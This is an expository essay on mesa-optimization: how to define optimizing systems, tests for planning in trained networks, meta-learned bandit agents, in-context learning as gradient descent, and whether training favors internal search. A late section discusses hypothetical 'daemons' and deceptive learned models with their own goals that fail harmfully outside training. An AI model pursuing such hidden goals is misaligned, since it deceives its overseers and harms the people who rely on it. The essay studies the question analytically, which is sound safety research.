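Selection can also create controllers, as when engineers train a network in simulation to control a robot. A sophisticated search also needs some control of its own. Each evaluation uses up some of its limited time, so it has to choose well what to try next. Monte Carlo tree search makes this choice using the formula with the bonus for rarely tried actions, which comes from research on multi-armed bandits. Some algorithms model how good the untried options are likely to be and search that model for the most informative one to evaluate. This is worthwhile only if each evaluation takes a great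 deal of time or other resources.

### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so even if something disturbs it on the way. He does not try to identify which part of the system does the optimizing.

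His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$, with the update

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

With $\eta = 0.05$ and a first guess of 1, the estimate moves to 1.20, 1.33 and 1.39. If someone then overwrites it with 1.8, the next values are 1.35, 1.40 and 1.41, and the program still settles on 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

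A ball rolling into a valley is also an optimizing system, and so is a tree, which grows back after losing a branch. Billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The capped bottle does not qualify because its set of target states is no smaller than its basin. Water already in the bottle stays there, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. Flint also excludes a network that identifies faces in a single forward pass.

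He describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, which is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, while redirecting a tree's growth would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

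Flint's definition does not distinguish the two maze solvers. If either one controls a robot and someone moves the robot to another square after it sets off, the program will search again from there and a well-trained network will also head for the exit, so both robots are optimizing systems. Retargetability may distinguish them better. The program stores the exit's location in one place, whereas a network trained only on mazes with the exit in the same corner might have that location built into thousands of weights.

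A reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out learning, an essential part of AI. An agent can steer many different environments toward a goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that ability in the account, the reviewer argued, pandemics and runaway global warming become the same kind of risk as AI. The reviewer also noted that Flint's concept is essentially what mathematicians who study dynamical systems call an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges.

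### Internal and external optimization

One reviewer of Demski's essay proposed replacing selection and control with *internal optimization*, meaning search, and *external optimization*, meaning the behavior of Flint's optimizing systems. The tree is an external optimizer that does not search, but the reviewer thought that every internal optimizer was also an external one.

Another reader disagreed, because a search runs on a model. If the model is wrong, the system may search well without optimizing anything in its environment, like the maze program with the old map. The reviewer replied that the search still moves the computer's own memory toward a solution, so the claim holds if we draw the system's boundary around the computer. Drawing the boundary there makes the claim true but much less useful, since people worry about how optimizers affect the world outside them.

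### Searching the map or the territory

In *Search in Territory vs Search in Map* (2021), John Wentworth distinguished optimizers by where they search. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. One method is to compare each rock on a balance with the reference weight and with the best rock so far. Another is to weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, make the same comparisons there and fetch the chosen rock. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the first searches the rocks themselves (the territory), while the second searches a record of their weights (a map).

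A map takes work to make, but people can reuse it for questions they had not thought of when they made it, such as which rocks together weigh ten kilograms. Making a map also introduces new errors, for example from a faulty scale or from mixing up rocks, whereas searching the territory needs only a working balance.

Wentworth considers this the distinction behind most intuitions about selection and control, though the two distinctions do not coincide. For example, Demski counts evolution as selection, but it tests real organisms and therefore searches the territory. Some readers objected that a map is also physical, so the only real difference is where a system stores its information. This framing is helpful for neural networks, because a network that searches a map of the maze must have the map and the candidate routes somewhere in its activations.

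Wentworth ends his essay by asking how one would recognize such a map, or a search that runs on it. Filan had hoped for a definition that would settle this kind of question mechanically. In a later review of his own essay, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed one.

### Definitions that experiments can test

Researchers who examine particular networks have used narrower definitions. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, put the two tests for a causally represented plan into a formula. Given the network's present activations $z_t$ and a possible future state $s_k$, a simple model $m$, such as a linear probe, should usually give the action that the network will take there:

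$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t.$$

This should remain true after researchers edit $z_t$. Suppose a probe predicts, from the maze network's activations at the entrance, that the network will turn right at the third junction. If researchers then edit those activations until the probe predicts a left turn, the network should turn left at that junction.

Their definition of search allows incomplete plans and evaluation by a rough heuristic, but it requires a choice between competing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that their Sokoban network has a causally represented plan but does not search.

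What counts as an evaluation is open to dispute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same network, describes fragments of paths that grow, shrink back from obstacles and suppress weaker fragments that conflict with them. One could treat a fragment's strength as the network's estimate of its value, which would make this a kind of search. One could also say that the activations only compete and the network does not estimate value at all.

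Bush and colleagues test each of their three requirements for planning separately. They test whether a network forms plans by listing concepts a planner would need, such as the direction in which a box will leave a square, and training probes for them. They test whether it evaluates the plans by watching the decoded plans develop and looking for signs that the network avoids or repairs bad ones. Finally, they edit a plan and check whether the network carries out the edited version.

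A hypothesis can fail these tests. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's action a fixed number of steps ahead, but these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw puzzle. The researchers concluded that the network does not store its plan as a numbered list of moves.

Their definition of planning is close to the usual one in neuroscience, where planning means choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. It requires less than the definition of search above. A network that proposed one route, found a wall across it and proposed another would count as planning, even if it never held two routes at once or compared their values.

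The evaluation condition is the hardest to establish, because an answer can improve step by step without any evaluation, as in Mittal and colleagues' models. To show that a network evaluates its plans, it would help to find a plan's predicted consequence in the activations, change it, and see whether the network abandons the plan.

For language models, the future actions are tokens. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for a feature (a direction in the activations) that promotes a particular later token before the model has reached it. They then suppress the feature and let the model continue. They count this as planning if the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears from the output. If the later token was already in the prompt, they give no verdict, because the model may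 just be attending to it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) similarly requires that the early representation help cause the goal token and that the tokens in between make that token more likely.

A model that selects "rabbit" as the rhyme when it starts a line, then selects the other words to lead to it, could pass both tests without evaluating any other rhyme. The tests therefore detect *look-ahead*, which means using represented future steps to choose the present one, rather than search.

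## Learned controllers and learners without explicit search

In 2020 Demski applied his distinction between selection and control to trained networks. He separated *mesa-searchers*, which try out options internally, from *mesa-controllers*, which steer toward an outcome without doing so. Only mesa-searchers are mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition.

Demski was responding to an argument about a DeepMind experiment. The researchers had trained agents by reinforcement learning and then frozen their weights, yet the agents still improved at each new task as they worked on it. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization is common. One reader replied that the agents might be following a simple rule of thumb. Demski agreed that the experiment did not show that the agents were searching. But he did not want to dismiss mesa-controllers, because an agent that learns as it acts can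 do much more than a thermostat.

### Learning with frozen weights

Wang et al. (2018) proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to become a learning system of its own. To show that this could work, they trained a recurrent network on bandit problems with two levers, each paying out with an unknown probability. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed.

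The same group had already described the method in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). A network with 48 recurrent units trained on 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, with new payout probabilities in each episode. The researchers then froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes, clearing the network's memory before each one. They measured *regret*, the expected winnings lost by pulling the worse lever. If the levers pay out with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.5 to the regret.

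The frozen network had less regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (the source of the bonus for rarely tried actions in Monte Carlo tree search). It had more regret than the Gittins index method, which is optimal for this problem. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance. Only the network's activations could change during an episode, so they had to be the source of the improvement. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and Chen, 2016) used a similar design, in which a "slow" learning algorithm trains a "fast" one. The network's weights encode the fast algorithm, and its activations store that algorithm's state on the current problem.

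The network learned a strategy adapted to its training problems. When the two levers' win probabilities always summed to 1, a win on one lever was also evidence against the other, and a network trained on such problems found the better lever sooner. It did worse on problems where the levers were independent.

In another version there were eleven levers. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever paid 5. Episodes lasted five pulls. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first and then the best lever for the rest of the episode, which earns 20.55 on average. A player who tried the ordinary levers one by one until finding the best one, then kept pulling it, would average 11.

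The informative lever was in the same place in every episode, so training could have stored the whole strategy as a rule (pull lever eleven, then pull the lever it points to), even though giving up an immediate reward for information looks like planning.

The researchers also gave a network the two-step task that psychologists use to distinguish habit from planning. Its choices matched the pattern expected from planning, although it was trained with a model-free algorithm. In the 2016 version, each first choice led to the same second screens with the same probabilities throughout training. A stored rule could therefore produce this pattern by choosing whichever option usually leads to the screen that last gave a reward. Wang and colleagues warned that the pattern has other interpretations. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*,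 noted that it was still unclear which algorithm such networks learn.

The reader who suggested a rule of thumb was describing a different task, modeled on an experiment with monkeys. The network sees two unfamiliar images for six trials, and choosing the same one is rewarded each time. The best networks chose correctly from the second trial on. According to the reader, a network could do well by usually picking the image that had earned the most reward over the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random. This rule requires some memory, but the network does not have to predict the consequences of its actions.

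There is some evidence for a more flexible procedure. When payouts drifted, the network's choices roughly followed a standard learning rule,

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V),$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of a lever, $r$ is the latest reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The best-fitting $\alpha$ was higher when payouts changed quickly. In the 2018 experiments, about 37% of the recurrent units tracked how fast the payouts were changing. This suggests that the network adjusts how much it relies on recent rewards, which is more than the reader's rule would do. It is still not a search.

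### Why a good policy depends on history

A critic of the excitement argued that the result should not have surprised anyone. The payout probabilities are hidden, so the best policy has to use earlier rewards, just as a good Pong player has to look at the ball. Reinforcement learning often finds nearly optimal policies. On a bandit problem, such a policy will try both levers and then settle on one, which people will call learning. The critic thought the experiment provided almost no evidence about whether the weights encode a search.

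A bandit player needs very little memory to do this. In the first experiment, every payout probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses on a lever, its expected payout on the next pull is therefore

$$\frac{w+1}{w+l+2}.$$

After three wins and one loss, this is 4/6, or about 0.67. The best possible player needs only the four counts of wins and losses on the two levers and a fixed rule that turns those counts into a choice. A trained network can store the rule in its weights and update the counts in its activations.

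*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes trained memory as a summary of everything in the past that helps to predict what comes next. Training produces both the summary and the procedure for updating it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared trained networks with ideal agents that update their beliefs by the rules of probability. On prediction and bandit tasks, the two behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal states. The simulation result is better evidence than behavior alone that the networks had learned to update beliefs, though updating beliefs does not require comparing options.

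*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) tested agents whose recurrent weights stayed frozen during training, while the rest of the network learned to use the memory they provided. These agents retained information for long periods and performed competitively with far fewer trainable weights. An agent can therefore respond to its history even if its recurrent connections are never trained, although the trained parts might still have learned how to learn from what the memory holds.

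Demski suggested that training may put a second learner inside the network because the training algorithm itself learns too slowly or doesn't adjust its learning rate to the situation. In the 2018 experiments, the learning rate for the weights was 0.00005, so a few rewards would barely change them, and the episode would end before the weights had changed enough to favor the better lever. A commenter added that training can only respond to an action after the agent has taken it, so anything the agent must work out before acting has to be computed in the activations.

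### From forecasting rain to learning

Demski used weather prediction to show how a network could come to look like a learner without any obvious point at which it became one. In the example, a network with frozen weights predicts whether tomorrow will be rainy or sunny. The table lists four climates, from most to least regular.

| Climate | What a good forecast depends on |
|---|---|
| Rain always lasts exactly two days | Whether today is the first or second day of rain |
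| Tomorrow tends to be like today | Today's weather |
| The longer it has rained, the likelier more rain becomes | The length of the current streak |
| The pattern itself keeps changing | The recent record, and the pattern it suggests |

Nobody would describe the first forecaster as learning after training. In the second climate, the network predicts a higher chance of rain after one rainy day, which someone could describe as learning from a single example. In the third, the forecasts keep improving as a rainy spell goes on, which is the kind of improvement the bandit experiment measured.

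In the last climate, rain and sun may alternate for a while, then follow a cycle of two rainy days and one sunny day, and later come at random. Storing a separate response to every possible record would take an enormous network. At some point, storing a general procedure that infers the current pattern from recent days becomes simpler. Demski thought such a network might count as having learned a learning algorithm, although at every stage it is also just a good model of the probability of rain given the past.

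### Recognizing a task and learning one

Language models raise the same problem. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to perform a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do this with arithmetic. One critic thought the example sums probably identified the text as arithmetic, which the model had already learned in training, rather than teaching it to add.

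Demski wanted to reserve the term *mesa-learner* for networks that have learned a general-purpose way to learn, not networks that only recognize which familiar task they have been given. Suppose a prompt pairs three English words with their French translations and then gives a fourth English word. A model that learned French in training only has to recognize that the task is translation. If the second word in each pair came from an invented code, the model would have to learn the code from the examples.

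One way to write down recognition is

$$p(y\mid x, C) = \sum_\tau p(y\mid x,\tau)\,p(\tau\mid C),$$

where $C$ is the set of examples, $x$ is the new question, $y$ is the answer and $\tau$ runs over the tasks the model knows. The examples affect only $p(\tau\mid C)$, the probability the model gives to each task. It does not acquire a new way to get from $x$ to $y$.

The difference matters for predicting what a model can do. If it only recognizes tasks, it has only the abilities at run time that training gave it. A model that learns new tasks from its input could gain abilities that nobody tested.

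But the formula also shows why the distinction is blurry. If the "known tasks" include every possible straight line, giving each one a probability amounts to fitting a line to the examples, which is ordinary learning. Demski's own borderline case was a Harry Potter parody in an unusual style, which draws on much that the model already knows but may combine it in a new way.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

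For some small transformers, researchers can say exactly how a network learns from its examples. Suppose the prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_*$, and the task is to predict the corresponding output with a linear model $\hat y = Wx$. The average squared error on the examples is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|Wx_i - y_i\|^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from $W=0$ with step size $\eta$ gives

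$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = W_1x_* = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i^\top x_*).$$

An attention head computes a vector called a *query* at the current position, and a *key* and a *value* at every position it can read from. It scores each position by taking the dot product of its key and the query, then sums the values, weighted by the scores. Standard attention first passes the scores through softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. *Linear* attention omits the softmax, so its output is $P\sum_i v_i(k_i^\top q)$, where $P$ is a matrix of weights. If the key is $x_i$, the value is $y_i$, the query is $x_*$ and $P$ multiplies by $\eta/n$, this output equals the prediction above.

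For example, the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) lie on the line $y=2x$. With $x_*=3$ and $\eta=0.4$, the three scores are 3, 6 and −3. The scores multiplied by their values add up to 36, so the output is $36\times0.4/3=4.8$. One step of gradient descent moves the slope from 0 to 1.6, which gives the same prediction. A second step would raise the slope to 1.92 and the prediction to 5.76, closer to the correct answer of 6.

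This shows only that suitable weights exist. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues also trained single layers of linear attention on random regression problems, and the layers' predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, for random linear regression data, the layer with the lowest training loss performs such a step, which gives a reason for the match.

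The step is a kind of direct optimization, since it computes a new linear model for each prompt, but it is not a search, because it does not compare models. One could also describe the same arithmetic without mentioning optimization, as an average of the $y_i$ weighted by the similarity between $x_i$ and $x_*$. The optimization account is more informative when a network has several layers whose predictions improve as they would with repeated steps.

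### Transformers trained to predict the next item

The 2022 networks were trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. A year later, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, turned to next-token prediction, the way language models are trained, though their tokens were lists of numbers. In the simplest task, each item came from multiplying the previous one by a matrix and adding noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so memorizing one would not help. The researchers hypothesized that the network estimates the matrix as it reads, by lowering

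$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the item at time $t$ and $\Phi$ is the estimated matrix, which exists only in the activations.

Several findings supported this. The first layer combined each item with the one before it, which gave later layers the pairs they needed for the sum. Linear probes predicted the next item better at each successive layer. As sequences grew longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer with standard attention fell almost exactly as much as the error of seven steps of the researchers' algorithm, which they had tuned for its own performance, not to imitate the network. In simpler networks with only linear attention, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head reproduced what 3,200 trained weights did.

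The algorithm is more elaborate than plain gradient descent, because most of the layers transform the data so that a single gradient step gets close to the best-fitting matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues called this mesa-optimization, but described their result as a toy model and said more work was needed outside this controlled setting.

### Doubts about language models

Models trained on these sequences differ greatly from language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) separated two claims that people had conflated. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on some task, which the constructions prove. The second is that ordinary training on text produces such weights, and that this explains in-context learning.

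They found little in real models to support the second claim. For a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the 2022 construction's key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices are much less sparse. The construction also requires dividing by the number of examples, with no explanation of how a model would obtain that number.

Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order. LLaMA's answers depended on the order of the examples in its prompt, and were more sensitive to it than variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the examples favored different tokens than putting them in the prompt did, and needed many more examples. The fine-tuned model sorted news articles by topic with 42% accuracy when trained on eight examples and 69% when trained on 512.

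These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small model hidden in the activations, because nobody knows where in LLaMA that model would be. Shen and colleagues tried updating the value matrix of a single layer, but could not test every possibility. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis, and suggested that models may instead recognize a task and apply what they already know about it.

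A newer line of theory applies to more realistic transformers but makes a weaker claim. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the weights of its MLP. Say that attention sends the MLP the activations $h$ without the examples and $h+\delta$ with them. For the MLP's first weight matrix $W$,

$$W(h+\delta)=\left(W+\frac{(W\delta)h^\top}{\|h\|^2}\right)h.$$

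The block therefore responds as if the examples had changed $W$, although $W$ stays fixed. As the model reads more tokens, these implied changes follow a formula that resembles gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to later blocks and all positions in the prompt, and confirmed it on simple regression tasks. It had not yet been tested on large models.

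But the equation above is true for any $W$, including random, untrained weights. It validly describes what a prompt does, but it cannot show that training has produced a learning algorithm, let alone one that lowers a useful objective. *Context Collapse* (January 2026), an overview, lists gradient descent as one theoretical account of in-context learning, alongside the idea that models average over hypotheses that fit the examples. The two accounts can coincide in simple cases such as linear regression. It is still unclear which better describes large language models.

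### Fitting examples and pursuing outcomes

Even when a transformer optimizes internally, as in the 2023 experiments, its objective is to fit the sequence it has read. Suppose the sequence is a record of a room's daily temperatures. The network can lower $L_t(\Phi)$ only by changing $\Phi$, its estimate of how one day's temperature depends on the previous day's. Warming the room would not help, because $L_t(\Phi)$ sums only over temperatures already recorded.

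The bandit network, by contrast, takes actions that affect its rewards. If it keeps an estimate of each lever's payout, it improves the estimates by fitting past rewards and chooses levers to gain future ones. A language model could combine fitting data with steering toward an outcome in a less obvious way. If its prompt contains a skilled chess player's moves, a model that fits them well may produce moves that win games, although its internal objective is only to match the examples.

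An objective of this kind can still be wrong for the task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers regression problems as the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. The networks had learned to treat each item as determining the next, so they also tried to predict $x_2$ from $y_1$, which is impossible because the two are unrelated. Their errors rose at first and fell only after more examples. Training a single extra token to mark the end of each pair considerably improved the predictions.

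## Whether training favors internal search

Small transformers trained on sequences of numbers learned to optimize internally without comparing alternatives. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons why training might go further and produce a search, and some why it might not. They argued from theory because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

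### Diverse tasks

One argument assumes that good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can supply the bits by tuning the network's rules, or the network can supply them by searching when it receives a problem.

The other premise is that a tuned rule has to work on every problem the network will meet, while a search only has to find a good action for the problem at hand. In tic-tac-toe a few rules give perfect play, so a search would add nothing. In chess most positions are new, and a search can handle a new position immediately. If both premises hold, training gains more from building a search as the problems become more varied.

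As support, Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the best programs for chess, shogi and Go used a hand-written tree search. They thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well. But *Chessformer* (2026) notes that networks trained to reproduce a strong engine's judgments have since reached grandmaster strength without a search program. Chess now supports the argument only if those networks search internally.

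### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues put the argument into a formula. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend. It spends $f(x)$ bits on building a search that contributes $x$ bits to every problem, and divides what is left among the $N$ kinds. The best choice of $x$ is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x,$$

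as long as $f(x)$ does not exceed $P$.

If $P=1000$ and $f(x)=10x^2$, each extra bit of search is harder to build than the one before. The slope of the expression is then $1-20x/N$, which is zero at $x=N/20$.

| Kinds of problem | Search, $x^*$ | Cost of building it | Tuning per problem | Total per problem | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
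| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search is a minor addition to a well-tuned network when there are 20 kinds of problem, but the network relies entirely on search when there are 200. Beyond 200, $x^*$ stays at 10 because search already uses the whole budget.

Most of this result comes from the assumption that the problems share nothing. Real problems usually share a lot. For example, dead ends look similar in many mazes, and losing a queen is bad in almost every chess position. If 5% of the tuning helps with every problem and training has to divide only the remaining 95%, the factor $1/N$ becomes $0.05+0.95/N$. For 200 kinds of problem, $x^*$ then falls from 10 to about 0.9, and it never rises above 1 however many kinds there are.

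The model also assumes that a search for 200 kinds of problem is no harder to build than a search for 20. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm, although they admit that the difficulty would depend somewhat on the environment. A search also needs a way to predict what actions do, and the rules of chess don't help with that in a maze. The formula adds the two contributions, whereas in AlphaZero the tuned network makes the search much more effective. Hubinger and colleagues call theirs a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It shows how diversity could favor search, but it can't be used to work out how diverse a real task must be for that to happen.

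### Compression

The second argument in the 2019 paper, which does not require diverse problems, assumes that some tasks need a complicated policy and that training favors simple networks. A search can store a complicated policy compactly, because the network only has to encode how to find good actions rather than the actions themselves.

For a maze with 10,000 junctions and three choices at each, a list of the correct turns takes about 16,000 bits, or two kilobytes. A program that explores any maze can be shorter. If training favored the shortest description, it might therefore produce a general maze solver even when trained on only one maze. Compression would not help a network memorize labels for random noise, because noise has no structure to exploit.

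There is some evidence that training favors simplicity. Designers often penalize large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how far this would favor mesa-optimizers in practice. They noted that evolution favors compact brain designs because DNA has to specify the brain indirectly. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

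Ivan Vendrov objected to this argument in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) on the grounds that a short program can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it is in order. Programmers like short programs because their time is worth more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a computation whose size is already fixed. In Vendrov's illustration, the network has at most 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. A search has to use some of that on candidates it will reject, and a better rule might accomplish more with the same resources.

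A search program is compact because it stores the body of a loop once and runs it many times. Search in a forward pass is also less compact, because a network without recurrence needs separate weights for each layer that carries out a step.

Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes. If no shortcuts exist, search wastes little computation, and a preference for simplicity could lead training to favor it. His claim was also only about search, so gradient descent might still produce a controller that represents a goal and steers toward it.

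### Disagreement over what counts as search

John Wentworth, whom Vendrov had quoted as a defender of the compression argument, replied that by search he meant anything that can take a problem from a broad class and return a solution, not a procedure that lists actions and scores them. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and consider few complete solutions, so such methods can be general without being slow.

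Vendrov answered that a person who evaluates a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching. Methods like Gauss-Jordan elimination do no searching at all, since they solve a set of linear equations without trying any candidate answers. He proposed AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of a highly skilled program that very likely does not compare many options, though he was guessing about its internals.

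Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The computation needed to list options is a reason to doubt that networks generate and compare complete plans. It gives little reason to doubt that training will produce general problem solvers, because a problem solver may not list many options. A commenter suggested that a network could learn many heuristics and use them to search efficiently. This mixture seems more plausible than heuristics or search alone, and it would make the search harder to recognize.

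### Partly built searches

Even if a network that searches would perform best, gradient descent has to reach it by small steps that mostly improve performance. To search a maze, for example, a network has to propose routes, predict where they lead and compare them. A network that can propose routes but not compare them may gain nothing from proposing them. A heuristic such as "prefer corridors that head toward the exit" helps right away, and training can refine it gradually.

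Suppose we change the toy model so that a search requires 500 bits before it contributes anything, and $10x^2$ more after that. With 100 kinds of problem, the best network with a search gets 7.5 bits per problem, which is worse than the 10 bits available from tuning alone. With 200 kinds, the best network with a search gets 7.1 bits per problem and the best network without one gets 5. But each problem would lose up to 2.5 bits of tuning before the search contributed anything, so a process that accepts only improvements would not start building the search.

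The obstacle is smaller if each part is useful on its own. Predicting where a corridor leads could improve a heuristic long before the network compares routes, and comparing two corridors one step ahead could help before the network can look any further. The argument therefore makes search less likely to appear suddenly, but it does not rule out search developing gradually.

Hubinger and colleagues expected networks that can save intermediate results, such as recurrent ones, to be more likely to learn search and so become mesa-optimizers, because they have more time to compute. A penalty on running time makes learned search less likely, because it favors networks that store solutions worked out during training. Designers can also reduce the benefit of learned search by supplying a hand-written search or by training separate systems on narrow tasks.

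### The smallest circuit for a problem

The effect of time penalties led Hubinger and colleagues to a speculative conjecture about *boolean circuits*, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates without loops. Among the circuits that solve a problem, they conjectured, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates can be a mesa-optimizer. If a circuit searches for an answer, perhaps a smaller one could contain the result of the search.

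Paul Christiano had asked a narrower question in *Open question* (2018), which was whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a reasoner with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves them. Intuitively it could not, because if the daemon always concludes that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could omit that reasoning and just predict. But Christiano had no precise definition of a daemon. The possibility that a daemon's computation is so scrambled that no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit also rules out the most obvious kinds of proof.

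Hubinger proposed a counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Each task is to label a new image, given some labeled ones. He assumed that, with enough such tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them all would train a model internally and then run it. He also assumed that on at least one task this model would be deceptive, meaning that it would fail in a harmful way outside training. He then combined the tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same one, so it still produces the deceptive model, which is itself under no pressure to be small.

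The conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. One commenter noticed that the proof does not depend on what "deceptive" means, and would equally transfer any other property from a set of tasks to a single task. Another asked why the smallest circuit would train a model instead of containing a finished one, or a table of answers. Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm does not. He thought it would be hard to do better than gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function in a very large family. The objector agreed that a table would do worse, but still expected good heuristics to need less computation than learning.

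The bowl example is a good reason to doubt the broad conjecture, at least for tasks that are themselves optimization problems. It does not show that a small circuit would have harmful goals of its own. Either way, the consequences for real training are limited, since gradient descent trains a network of fixed size and does not minimize circuit size.

### Predicting people who plan

Another proposed counterexample involves a game against a skilled opponent. The smallest circuit that predicts the opponent's moves might have to reproduce the opponent's planning. The same could be true of any network trained to imitate people, including a language model trained on their writing.

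Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument about tasks that involve people. Predicting what people will do may require reasoning about how they pursue goals, and perhaps a process resembling human judgment. A network with machinery for reasoning about optimization could then reuse it to optimize.

A network trained by imitation has to predict only the demonstrator's outputs, which may not require copying the search that produced them. If the demonstrator looks two junctions ahead in a maze, with three ways to go at each, there are only nine partial routes to consider, and the network could store rules for the common patterns. A demonstrator who reliably finds the best route through 20 such junctions is choosing among about 3.5 billion, and the network couldn't feasibly store a response to every layout. It might still find regularities that predict the choice without comparing routes.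 How strongly imitation favors search therefore depends on how far ahead the demonstrators plan and how regular their choices are.

A predictor also has to reproduce mistakes, and a search may remove them. Maia is a family of networks trained to predict the moves of chess players at different ratings. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues found in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that adding a tree search made Maia's predictions worse. Even a version trained on players rated 1900 predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100, which matched the best result that any of the strong chess engines they tested achieved for players at any level.

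### Inferring how much a demonstrator searched

A search can predict a person's mistakes if it stops where the person would have stopped. Suppose someone prefers the east exit of a maze but leaves by the west exit whenever the route east is complicated. A common model of imperfect choice adds random noise to the best decision. It cannot explain this pattern, because the noise depends on how good the options are, not on how hard they are to find. A model with a limited search can explain it, since the person may not have found the route east.

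Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer the length of the search along with the goal. Their model gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_\beta p(\beta\mid\eta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta),$$

where $R$ is the goal, $\beta$ is the number of search steps and $\eta$ describes how much a particular person or group tends to search. The method works with algorithms that can stop at any time and return their best answer so far. One long run then also provides the answers for all the shorter budgets.

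They first tried it on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of different values. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of actions, compared with 20% for the noise model. This was an easy test, because the agents searched in exactly the way the model assumed.

Human chess players were a harder case. A network trained only to imitate them predicted 42.06% of their moves. Adding a tree search of fixed length raised this to 43.64%, and inferring a search budget for each rating group raised it to 44.17%. The inferred budgets were larger for stronger players and for games with more time per move, as expected if they measured how much the players were thinking.

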